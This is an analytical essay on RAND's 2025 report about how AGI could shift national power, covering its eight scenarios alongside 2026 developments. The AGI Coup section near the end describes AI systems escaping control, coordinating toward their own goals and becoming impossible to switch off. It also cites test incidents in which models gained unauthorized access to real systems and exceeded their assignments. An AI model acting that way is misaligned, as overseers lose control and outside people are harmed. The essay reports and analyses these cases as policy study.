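# RAND's 2025 report on how artificial general intelligence could affect the rise and fall of nations

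## What the report is and how its eight scenarios were made

RAND is a nonprofit research organization that advises governments on public policy, including defense. In July 2025 it published a report on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) could change the balance of power among states. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight futures. The United States comes out stronger in some, and China gains in others. In the rest, states lose power to private groups or to the AI systems themselves, or nobody finishes building AGI. RAND's newsletter announcement, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), quoted Pavel, Ke and colleagues as warning that they "cannot overstate how imperative it is for policymakers to begin preparing now."

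The report defines AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task that humans can, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as machines that far outperform humans in every field. In a footnote, the authors say they care less about the definition than about what very capable AI would do to geopolitics. Other RAND reports define AGI less demandingly. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) requires only that a system match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test.

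The choice matters most for dates. Pavel and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that machines would automate all human tasks by 2047. Sarma and colleagues distinguish two answers from that survey. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, but the median for the full automation of labor, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116. The 2047 date therefore covers only capability, while most of the eight scenarios, none of which is dated, also require armies, firms and governments to use AGI.

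### Authors, center and money

Seven people wrote the report. Barry Pavel was then vice president and director of RAND's National Security Research Division, and also directed the National Defense Research Institute, a federally funded research center within the division. Gregory Smith and Lea Sabbag were policy analysts, and Ivana Ke was a research assistant who focused on China and Taiwan. Sophia Brown-Heidenreich was a fellow of RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and Ashwin Acharya and Yusuf Mahmood were adjunct fellows there. Pavel no longer holds the post, and RAND (2026) announced in May 2026 that Anu Narayanan, acting director since February, would lead the division.

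The Technology and Security Policy Center, which produced the report, sat in a different division, Global and Emerging Risks. The center's stated purpose was to develop options that advance the security of the United States and its allies, which partly explains why the authors judge every future by its effect on American power. On October 1, 2025, RAND merged the center with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology.

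Gifts from RAND supporters and income from RAND's operations paid for the research. The funding statement does not name any donors. RAND publishes a list of philanthropic supporters for its Global and Emerging Risks division, including Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, but the list does not link any of them to this project.

### The 2023 paper

The report had a forerunner with nearly the same title. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023), in *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, looked at AI in general and at the near term. Four of the eight authors, Pavel, Ke, Sabbag and Smith, went on to write the AGI report. Their question in November 2023 was who would control the development of AI, and they sketched four answers:

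- **US companies.** Washington leaves private firms to develop AI without meaningful regulation, and officials go on lagging behind the engineers.
- **The US government.** Fear of catastrophe leads it to nationalize computing resources and run AI development itself, much as it ran the Manhattan Project.
- **China.** Huawei, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announce a breakthrough that Western policymakers did not see coming.
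- **A public-private consortium.** Governments, companies, universities and civil society groups develop and test AI together.

The two publications differ somewhat on China. The experts whom Pavel and colleagues consulted in 2023 thought China "highly unlikely to produce a major new advance in AI," because the United States was better at empowering private innovation, but they expected that China might lead in applying existing technology. In 2025 Pavel and colleagues call China the "current pacing threat," a defense planner's term for the rival against which the United States measures itself. Virtually all their interviewees ranked China second in the world, citing its many developers, large technology companies and state support. These judgments are compatible, because a country can be a strong second without producing many breakthroughs. Even the 2025 scenario of Chinese dominance depends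 more on commercialization and surveillance than on a scientific breakthrough.

The change is much larger on whether governments can control the inputs to AI. In 2023, Pavel and colleagues wrote that AI lacks the chokepoints on which nuclear nonproliferation depends. They said that companies large and small could get data and computing power, and that controls on hardware would not be enough in the long run. They advised building resilience because policies of denial alone would fail. Two years later, Pavel and colleagues argue that export controls on advanced chips could determine whether the world has a few clusters of compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI models) or many.

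They do not explain the change or include the 2023 paper in their reference list. Part of the change probably comes from the subject. Training the most advanced models takes far more compute than most uses of AI, so chips limit AGI more than they limit AI in general. They also say it is unclear whether control of semiconductors would be enough to secure an American advantage, and the export controls fail in one of their eight scenarios.

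### From reading to interviews

The authors began with a literature review. They searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "geopolitics and AI" and "AI forecasting," found the field "highly undertheorized," and added statements from industry, independent journalists and technologists. They then drafted scenarios, assuming that AGI is possible and will be transformative.

The RAND researchers chose scenarios for the size of their effects, without regard to probability. They included tail risks (events of low probability and high impact) because, they argue, even a small chance of catastrophe can call for a policy response. They quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who warned of a tendency in planning "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." Sarma and colleagues make a similar argument, noting that defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely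 one is.

This argument is useful for deciding which dangers deserve a plan, but less so for choosing between plans. Tight chip controls, for example, support American leadership in some of the eight scenarios but help push China toward war in another. Without at least rough odds for each scenario, a policymaker can't weigh that benefit against that risk.

Next came 26 semistructured interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, some of them former policymakers. The authors picked prominent commentators, with a preference for people who had written on geopolitics, technology and AI together. Each conversation was to last about an hour. RAND promised confidentiality and undertook to destroy the notes after publication. The interview script has the facilitator announce four possible outcomes for the governance of AGI and then list five:

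- **New Renaissance** (governance wins): humanity keeps AGI in check, and development under controls drives an age of scientific progress.
- **The Corked Bottle** (governance wins): people judge the risks too great and halt development.
- **The New AI-Driven Enlightenment** (governance loses): AGI wins, no form of governance is feasible, and the role of humans is uncertain.
- **The SuperAGIPower** (governance loses): one country or alliance harnesses AGI and leaves everyone else out.
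- **Anarchy** (governance loses): nonstate actors harness AGI, and states weaken in a "neomedieval" world.

The facilitator asked the experts whether humanity was on a path to AGI, then which of these outcomes was most likely, which was preferable, and what else policymakers should consider. The facilitator then asked which outcome would become most likely in two hypothetical cases. In the first, the private sector leads and the US government largely struggles to understand or influence what it is doing. In the second, the government takes over by nationalizing the compute needed for training or controlling the use of large datasets, as it once took control of nuclear technology. These cases are close to the first two scenarios of the 2023 paper.

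Pavel and colleagues do not count the answers. Their summary of the interviews uses words like "many," "some" and "virtually all," so readers cannot tell which draft the 26 experts thought most likely, although the interview script included that question for each of them. The summary records worry about AGI in private hands and interest in partnerships between governments and developers, but nothing specific about what the interviewees expected from a government takeover. If RAND kept its promise about the notes, nobody can now count the answers.

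The authors then used the interviews and further reading to turn the drafts into eight scenarios. Only The Corked Bottle kept its name. The bigger change was to sort the futures by who gains power, with the United States as the reference point, instead of by whether governance succeeds. None of the drafts had named a country. Interviewees commented on the drafts but never saw the final eight, so their views shaped the published scenarios but did not test them.

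### What the authors took from assumption-based planning

The authors say they "drew inspiration" from assumption-based planning, a method RAND developed for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out five steps. Planners identify the important assumptions behind an existing plan, meaning those whose failure would force them to change it. They work out which of these could fail within the period the plan covers. They define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show that an assumption is becoming more or less vulnerable. Then they choose shaping actions, to try to control whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions, to prepare the organization in case it fails.

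Dewar's later book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, explains the steps using a plan for dinner on a restaurant patio. The plan assumes good weather, and a morning forecast of rain is a signpost. Calling ahead to reserve the table is a shaping action. Asking a neighbor today whether you could borrow their car on Friday if yours breaks down is a hedge.

In the original method, planners build scenarios late in the process. They take an assumption that might fail, imagine a world in which it has failed, and ask what they would wish they had done. The 2025 authors have no plan to test, so they start from an imagined world and reason back to the assumptions that would produce it. Borrowing part of the method is legitimate, since Dewar and colleagues saw value in stopping early to get people thinking differently about uncertainty. They warned that more than about six worlds become unwieldy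 but allowed a dozen or more when the aim is to explore, so eight is reasonable.

The report's most serious omission is that no scenario lists events or thresholds to watch, although Pavel and colleagues say they used the method to identify signposts toward each world. Each scenario opens with a vignette, a short fictional description of the outcome, followed by a discussion of "key assumptions and their implications." Readers who want to know whether the world is moving toward one of these futures have to derive the indicators from that discussion.

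### The two axes

Interviewees repeatedly raised the question of how many actors would be able to develop AGI, and the authors made this their first axis. Development is centralized when one actor or a small coalition leads it, and decentralized when several or many actors develop AGI at about the same time. High costs, export controls and rules about who may do AI research favor centralization. A technical breakthrough that made training cheap would favor decentralization. Sharing research could favor centralization if it happens inside a formal coalition, or decentralization if it happens in the open. Copying also matters, because a trained model is mostly software and will probably spread if its owners let it.

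The second axis is the geopolitical outcome. Experts disliked a simple choice between America "winning" and "losing," so the authors chose four outcomes. AGI can empower the United States, empower its adversaries, weaken both, or never arrive because someone halts its development. The authors measure changes in national power against each country's position before AGI. They also considered a fifth outcome, in which the United States and its adversaries both gain at the expense of everyone else, but included it in the first two, reasoning that such gains usually favor one side.

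| Geopolitical outcome | Decentralized development | Centralized development |
|---|---|---|
| AGI empowers the United States | 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | 5. The New '90s |
| AGI empowers US adversaries | 2. Cold War 2 | 6. Authoritarian Advantage |
| AGI weakens both | 3. The Wild Frontier | 7. The AGI Coup |
| Development is halted | 4. The Corked Bottle | 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing |

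Pavel and colleagues write that they designed the scenarios to demonstrate that centralization is "a crucial determinant" of the outcome. The grid cannot demonstrate that, because every outcome appears in both columns. A reader who knows how many actors develop AGI still cannot tell who benefits. The differences between scenarios 5 and 6, and between scenarios 1 and 3, must come from the other assumptions about whether AGI favors attackers, how cheap it is, whether it suits authoritarian governments, and whether anyone can control it. Centralization may well matter a great deal, but the evidence for that is the interviewees' opinion.

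The report acknowledges that its eight scenarios are not exhaustive, and it does not offer them as a forecast. Any of the assumptions may prove false, which would make the scenarios that depend on it less useful. The report also notes that the interviewees were mainly AI experts, so the scenarios may lean toward technical factors and reflect those experts' shared blind spots. This is slightly at odds with its description of the interviewees as both AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and without a breakdown of the 26 it is hard to say how lopsided the group was.

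They also acknowledge that the axes are not independent. Government decisions before and during AGI's development help determine how many actors can build it, and technical change limits what governments can achieve. A single fact about costs could rule out several of the eight scenarios at once, even though they look equally possible on the page. If training a powerful model became cheap, any one country would struggle to keep a lasting lead, and scenarios 5 and 6 would both become much less plausible.

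## Four futures in which many actors develop AGI

Pavel and colleagues' four decentralized scenarios differ mainly in how much AGI costs, whether chip controls work, and whether AGI helps attackers more than defenders. In the first three, both the United States and China have AGI, so any American advantage must come from something other than a monopoly on the technology.

### Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads

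Companies and research labs in the United States, Europe, China and Japan develop AGI at about the same time. These developers mostly control the systems, while governments decide who can buy the chips. Defensive military uses keep pace with offensive ones, so the military balance stays fairly stable. Widespread access to AGI also gives ordinary organizations cheaper protection against cyberattacks. American firms, universities and defense organizations adopt AGI quickly. The United States and its allies deny chips, data and other inputs to China and Russia, and the gap between the two sides widens.

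Pavel and colleagues write only that the chip controls keep China and Russia from fully exploiting their own breakthroughs. Because China already has AGI in this future, the controls must work by limiting how many copies it can run and how quickly it can train the next model. A Chinese model as good as the best American one would therefore not show that the controls had failed.

Pavel and colleagues admit that a technical lead might not bring a geopolitical advantage. A "fast follower," a country that copies the leader's advances soon after they appear, might get most of the benefit, but a follower without enough compute might never catch up. For this scenario, they assume that a technical lead, control of semiconductors or both will be enough to gain that advantage. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives some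 reason to doubt this. A state with AGI would still have to apply it to valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and CNAS expects that this will sometimes be unworkable. If so, scenario 1 depends more on adopting AGI quickly than on developing it first.

Revenue from adoption also has to pay for the research. Pavel and colleagues cite federal spending on AI of $4.5 billion in one year, while Microsoft alone expected to spend $80 billion in a fiscal year. If AGI did not earn money, private investors might stop funding it, and the government would have to cover a very large shortfall.

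The assumption that defense keeps pace with offense looks shakier after October 2026. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes "Black October," a wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities, as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. Lambert takes the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. Society may be fine if defenders catch up eventually, but scenario 1 requires them to keep up throughout.

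The scenario also relies heavily on the assumption that allies stay united. The United States does not control the semiconductor supply chain alone, so it cannot deny chips to China without its allies' help. Pavel and colleagues point to American cooperation with Japan and South Korea on export controls, and warn that divisions among allies would make the scenario less feasible. They also cite a study of SEMATECH as a model for coordination, which is an odd choice because American chipmakers founded that consortium in 1987 to recover ground they had lost to Japan, an ally.

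*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), describes events in June 2026 that gave allies a reason to worry about Washington. The American developer Anthropic had announced that it would give governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. It later lifted both restrictions.

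Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise middle powers to find chokepoints in the AI supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. They consider this valuable in almost every technological future. Scenario 1 depends on allies using the same kind of chokepoint against China. The two uses are compatible, and an ally with some leverage may be a more willing partner. But an ally that holds back cooperation as insurance against Washington does not offer the unified front that Pavel and colleagues describe.

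Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that the United States will have the most incentive and capacity to restrict access when progress is fast and the best systems are far ahead of the cheap alternatives. Scenario 1 ends with America's lead growing, so success could weaken the alliance that produced it unless Washington commits in advance to sharing access. The June episode does not prove that this would happen, since allies that temporarily lose access to a model will not necessarily start selling chips to China.

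Pavel and colleagues support this scenario with the examples of the internet, which the United States developed and spread first among its allies, and the Cold War semiconductor industry, in which steady investment built an American lead. They also mention the Space Race, in which simultaneous innovation prevented either superpower from controlling outer space alone. That example fits the next scenario better because it shows two rivals balancing each other.

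### Cold War 2

In this future, each superpower tries to deny the other the resources for AGI, and both fail. They end up with roughly equivalent systems, controlled by the two states and their large firms. Autonomous aircraft, ships and submarines make an accidental clash more likely, especially around Taiwan and the South China Sea. Each superpower also tries to lock other countries into its own AGI. Neither trusts the other enough to cooperate much on safety.

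The main assumption is that AGI remains as expensive as advanced AI is today, so smaller competitors cannot afford the data centers, chips and power. Scenario 1 therefore resembles Cold War 2 in that the United States and China both have AGI. The biggest difference is whether chip controls work.

Pavel and colleagues list a draw between the United States and China under "AGI empowers U.S. adversaries" because their axis measures change from each country's position before AGI, and the United States starts ahead. If the two finish level, China has gained on the United States. The vignette blurs this slightly, because it has the United States "maintain" rough parity while also losing its clear edge.

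The best available evidence of how close the two countries were to parity in late 2026 comes from comparing closed models with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

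The lag was shorter when the Chinese model came out, at 64 days. Two earlier Chinese models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3, were 130 and 95 days behind at release. Three releases are too few to establish a trend, but there is no sign in them that China is falling further behind. Raschka cautions that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too, so the true gap could be wider or narrower.

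The research group Epoch AI gets a similar figure with its own index, an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January 2026. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October 2026, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Hacking is closer to military power than most of what a general index measures, so the longer lag probably matters more for Cold War 2.

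Compute is much less evenly divided. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Two countries with equally good models would be far from equal if one could run seven times as many copies. The quality of China's models puts it close to the position it holds in Cold War 2, but the distribution of compute looks more like scenario 1.

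Cold War 2 also requires both governments to pursue AGI as fast as they can. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but so far does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley's. China could still reach parity by following closely and focusing on applications, but that rivalry would be calmer than the one in the vignette.

Pavel and colleagues use the Cold War arms race as an analogy to explain why each side turns new technology into weapons. They also cite biotechnology, where weak international coordination has held back common safety standards. But the Cold War is also evidence against their pessimism. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic weapons in 1972, when their arsenals were roughly equal. Parity may make agreement easier, because neither side has a lead to protect. Pavel and colleagues suggest greater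 transparency and Track Two diplomacy (talks between nongovernmental experts), but they don't explain why two evenly matched governments could not go further.

### The Wild Frontier

Cold War 2 turns into The Wild Frontier if AGI becomes cheap. Two superpowers can crowd out everyone else while only states and very large firms can afford to develop AGI, but they cannot stop small groups from catching up once those groups can afford it too. Governments, corporations, criminals and political radicals run AGI for their own purposes, and some of the less cautious ones train ASI. People give these systems tasks too complicated for anyone to check. Some systems malfunction and damage critical infrastructure, and states lose power as they try to cope with everything at once.

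Pavel and colleagues describe other ways for AGI to spread. New producers might learn to make advanced chips, thieves might steal a leading model's parameters, or a developer might publish them. Theft or publication could make AGI cheap to obtain even if it were very expensive to develop, so Cold War 2 could turn into The Wild Frontier more easily than the difference in development cost suggests. If Chinese companies reached AGI and kept publishing their best models, this could happen within months, even if training costs did not fall. Small groups would still lack the chips to run a large model at scale.

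Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, a published model, used security patches that had not yet reached users of the Firefox browser to identify the flaws they fixed. Without human help, it then built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Faster updates would make this method less effective, since it depends on the delay before users receive a fix. But almost any criminal group could afford that price, and the model trailed the best closed ones by half a year.

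It is less clear why states as a group would lose. They have AGI too, along with larger budgets than most of their opponents. In scenario 1, Pavel and colleagues argue that wide access to AGI makes society more resilient. The opposite result here requires either that AGI favor attackers or that accidents happen faster than governments can respond. They argue for the second condition, saying that safety standards break down when many developers compete, but they do not say whether AGI favors attackers in this scenario. They also argue that Washington may have to face unemployment from automation, AI-assisted crime and hostile states at the same time. This explains why governments would be overstretched, but not why criminals would benefit more from AGI than the police would.

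Pavel and colleagues compare this future to cyber operations, which many state and nonstate actors can carry out, and to American fears of nuclear proliferation in the 1960s. The cyber comparison is better because AGI, like malicious code, is software and could spread the same way. The nuclear comparison weakens the case for this scenario, since most of the states that Americans feared would soon have the bomb after China's first test in 1964 never built one. This was partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which is also the model for The Corked Bottle.

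### The Corked Bottle

In one future, an AI accident, such as a malfunction that damages critical infrastructure, frightens governments into signing a treaty that restricts AGI development and lets international monitors into their data centers. The United States and China both sign but keep funding powerful AI outside the limits. Verification is patchy, so each country watches the other for indirect signs of cheating, such as a burst of scientific breakthroughs or unusual economic growth. The treaty is fairly effective at keeping the technology from nonstate actors, so the two governments keep control of it.

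For this to happen, AGI must remain expensive or difficult to develop, so that few actors need watching, and the accident must come early enough for governments to act before the technology spreads. A late accident would leave the world in The Wild Frontier, where a treaty between two powers would do little good.

The Corked Bottle does not fit its own category. Pavel and colleagues define a halt as an outcome in which AGI never arrives and so has no effect on geopolitics. In this scenario, however, development continues in secret, the great powers explore military uses, and the geopolitical situation is "highly unstable." It is also unclear whether AGI exists, since nations "cautiously deploy these technologies" but might later field systems "bordering on AGI." Elsewhere in the report, Pavel and colleagues describe the category more loosely as development that is "halted or significantly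 delayed," and the scenario fits as a delay.

In the draft that the interviewees saw, development actually halted. Pavel and colleagues do not explain why they replaced this halt with a treaty that both sides evade. Development does halt in Mushroom Cloud Computing, but because of conflict, so none of the eight futures shows governments agreeing to stop and then stopping. The report therefore doesn't help policymakers who want to know what such an agreement would require or what they would give up by making it.

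The analogies make cheating look more natural than it is. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep weapons they already had while others promised not to build any. That resembles how the great powers in The Corked Bottle keep AGI away from third parties, but not how they restrain themselves. Pavel and colleagues also cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 as a case of rivals agreeing to limits while continuing to develop weapons. But that treaty also abolished a class of missiles and let each side inspect the other's sites, so if anything, it shows that two suspicious superpowers can verify an agreement when they want to.

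The outcome of this scenario depends on verification. Pavel and colleagues present the scenario as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country cheats for fear that the other will. But both governments also distrust their own AGI and fear large accidents, so they have an interest in slowing down if each can be sure the other will too.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) tries to design a deal that would provide that assurance. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, so governments can see what developers are doing and enforce limits instead of guessing from growth statistics. The deal also creates "mutually assured compute destruction," a version of nuclear deterrence in which the threat is to computing power.

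Plan A also differs from The Corked Bottle on proliferation. Pavel and colleagues have the great powers keep AGI to themselves, whereas Larsen and colleagues want openness to let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Openness removes much of the reward for secret work, but it also spreads knowledge that a reckless group could use, so the plan depends heavily on control of compute. Larsen and colleagues call the plan a recommendation, not a prediction, and they wrote a story in which the deal succeeds, so it is weak evidence that governments would accept such terms. However, it describes those terms in more detail than the RAND report does.

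The talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026 were far more modest. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and, according to CNAS, told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Xinhua reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) that the two countries' teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September. Later that month, after a summit in Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. Wu (2026) judged in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the steps toward cooperation were important.

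The White House called the new forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue." *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the forum's name does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over ASI. Its announced purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, which involves no limits on development or inspections of data centers. An incident channel could still help in the situation that opens The Corked Bottle, because governments that can talk during an accident are less likely to mistake it for an attack.

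Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, with Vladimir Putin. In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), Gideon Rachman concluded that the three presidents had agreed on nothing significant.

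## Four futures in which one actor leads

Pavel and colleagues introduce the centralized scenarios as cases of "clear dominance by a single actor," but only The New '90s fits this well. In Authoritarian Advantage, China dominates by using AGI better than its rivals. In The AGI Coup, several companies race each other, and in Mushroom Cloud Computing, nobody has AGI yet.

The centralized category allows for a coalition, but none of its four scenarios contains one, so readers can't compare American control of AGI with a joint international project. Some interviewees favored such a project, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, which would develop AGI on behalf of many countries. Others doubted this could work and preferred permanent American leadership with a few trusted partners.

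### The New '90s

American companies build AGI in an unusually close partnership with the US government. The technology is offense-dominant, meaning it helps attackers more than defenders. For example, it finds security flaws much more easily than it fixes them. The government therefore takes direct control of development and decides not to spread AGI widely. Foreign developers reach AGI more than a year later and take years longer to put it to use. Meanwhile, AGI speeds up American research in materials science, biology and manufacturing, and the United States decides who else shares the benefits.

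The meaning of direct control is unclear here, because Pavel and colleagues also write that the new data centers let "small and large companies alike" develop and deploy AGI. If AGI is dangerous enough to justify a government takeover, it seems too dangerous to leave to small companies. They may have licensed access in mind, but they don't say so.

The required lead is much larger than the gap between the best closed models and the best Chinese open-weight ones in late 2026. That gap was about three months overall and six to seven months in cybersecurity. A lag of years in applications is easier to imagine because the United States has far more computing capacity.

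Pavel and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the lead. Export controls could keep China short of compute, strict security could prevent theft from American labs, or foreign developers could fail to find methods that need less compute. They present these as alternatives, but a lasting lead probably needs all three. A rival short of chips could still steal a finished model or, if security prevented that, find a way to train its own with less compute.

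Even a secure lead would protect the United States less than the scenario implies. If AGI helps attackers more than defenders, a rival whose AI was a year behind could seriously damage American banks or power grids, unless defenders had used that year to fix the security flaws in them.

Events in late 2026 show how far Washington was from direct control. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They reported the weaknesses to the government. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work.

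VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, but two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US government's code-breaking agency, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One of the sources said Anthropic had been on hold since October. Anthropic and OpenAI don't announce a pause in their joint statement. They say they have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening safeguards on their models. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries.

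If the Reuters sources are right, three leading developers stopped a line of research because an intelligence agency asked them to. That is considerable influence, but the companies made the discoveries, chose to report them and still own the models. The request covered only one field. The NSA is considering stronger rules, including security clearances for researchers and a first look at significant findings, though it is unclear from The Jerusalem Post's story whether these would be binding.

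VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and compares the NSA's quiet scrutiny of unreleased systems to a secret regulatory regime. This gives the government something like a veto, whereas in The New '90s it directs development. The June order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models came closer to the scenario, because Washington decided who could use the technology. Security still differs greatly from the scenario, because the labs remain responsible for protecting the cryptography work, which intelligence officials worry China could steal.

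The same episode bears on whether AGI favors attackers over defenders. Newer encryption standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, don't share the weaknesses, so attackers would have an advantage only until organizations replaced the old encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned. If most of AGI's offensive advantages are temporary in this way, they are a stronger reason to give defenders a head start than to impose permanent government control.

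Pavel and colleagues admit that their historical analogies are weaker for this scenario. It takes its name from the decade after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal. But in the 1990s American primacy owed much to the collapse of the Soviet Union, and the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of advanced encryption.

Their other example, Britain's early lead in the industrial revolution, is more useful. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, yet Samuel Slater left in 1789 and helped bring mechanized cotton spinning to Rhode Island. Britain still stayed ahead for decades, since other countries could copy a machine faster than they could build an industrial economy. The United States might likewise keep a lead in applying AGI after losing its lead in developing it.

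The scenario also assumes that the United States depends far less on other countries than in scenario 1, and that its adversaries are too weak to challenge it. Both conditions would take years to bring about. The United States would need to make many more advanced chips at home, and China would see the lead growing while it could still respond. To reach the New '90s, the United States would therefore have to go through the dangerous period that Pavel and colleagues describe in Mushroom Cloud Computing, and they don't explain how it would do so peacefully.

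### Authoritarian Advantage

In this future, AGI suits authoritarian governments better than democracies. China leads in commercializing it and building it into everyday life. Automated surveillance lets the state control information, map people's relationships and identify dissidents with near-perfect accuracy. Robots replace low-skilled workers. China gains influence in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by offering surveillance systems, infrastructure and shared compute.

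The United States and its allies suffer from disinformation, unemployment and unrest. The US government turns to protectionism and brings manufacturing home to avoid depending on China. This slows growth and strains relations with allies that trade heavily with China.

In this scenario, China leads in adopting AGI but has no monopoly on it. Automation is also putting Americans out of work, so the United States evidently has very capable AI of its own. The scenario could be grouped with Cold War 2 among the decentralized futures, with the extra assumption that AGI favors autocracy. This matters for policy because reaching AGI first would not prevent the outcome, but helping displaced workers and keeping allies close might.

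Autocrats face what Pavel and colleagues, citing the economist Ronald Wintrobe, call the "dictator's dilemma." They need reliable information, but people who fear them tell them what they want to hear. A ruler can therefore gain power while learning less about whether policies work or who is really loyal. An AGI adviser has no career or family to protect, so it could report bad news that a minister would hide.

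This would help only if the AGI had accurate information. Local officials could still falsify the figures it relied on, and citizens who knew the state was watching would have more reason to hide their opinions. Surveillance could expose some of this, but the problems caused by the ruler's own demands are harder to overcome. A government that trains its AGI to repeat official doctrine may get worse advice on the subjects where that doctrine is wrong.

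Pavel and colleagues describe AGI as "inherently loyal and presumably truthful," without offering evidence for either quality. In The AGI Coup, they assume AGI is neither. Different scenarios can rest on different assumptions, but an AGI would be loyal only if its developers succeeded in aligning it. If they failed, a ruler who relied on one AGI for advice, policing and censorship would be unusually easy to manipulate or replace.

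The other evidence is thin too. The authors cite Chinese experiments with AI in urban planning, and surveillance systems that process billions of data points. These examples suggest that AI can strengthen a state, but not that it strengthens autocracies more than democracies. The authors also argue that privacy laws, civil liberties and public consultation could slow adoption in democracies. Yet the United States adopts AGI quickly in scenario 1, presumably with many of the same laws in place.

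Pavel and colleagues also treat automation unevenly, counting the replacement of workers as a success in China but a source of unrest in America. That makes sense only if China can support the people who lose their jobs or suppress their protests. They cite as a precedent Western fears during the Cold War that Soviet central planning might outperform markets. They acknowledge that those fears proved unfounded, but argue that AGI could fix weaknesses that Soviet planners could not. AGI could plausibly handle the volume of calculation, but Soviet planners also had to rely on false reports.

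### The AGI Coup

In this future, the developers lose control of AGI. A few well-funded companies race to build it and deploy it in high-value work such as chip design and software engineering. AI systems also speed up AI research, which quickly produces clearly superhuman systems. Armed forces hand them critical tasks, and organizations that hesitate fall behind. The safeguards fail, and the AGIs begin to work together toward goals of their own. By the time people notice the misbehavior, society depends too heavily on the systems to switch them off.

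Pavel and colleagues set out four assumptions behind this future, and the evidence for them gets weaker as they go.

They begin by assuming that capable AI can pursue goals that conflict with human interests. They cite experiments by Rohin Shah and colleagues in which AI systems trained by trial and error learned goals their designers had not intended, along with theoretical work suggesting that many kinds of autonomous agents would seek power. Newer evidence comes from commercial models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests, after being told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 went beyond its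 assignment in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The models were given hacking tasks in all these tests, so the incidents are better evidence of recklessness than of a desire for power.

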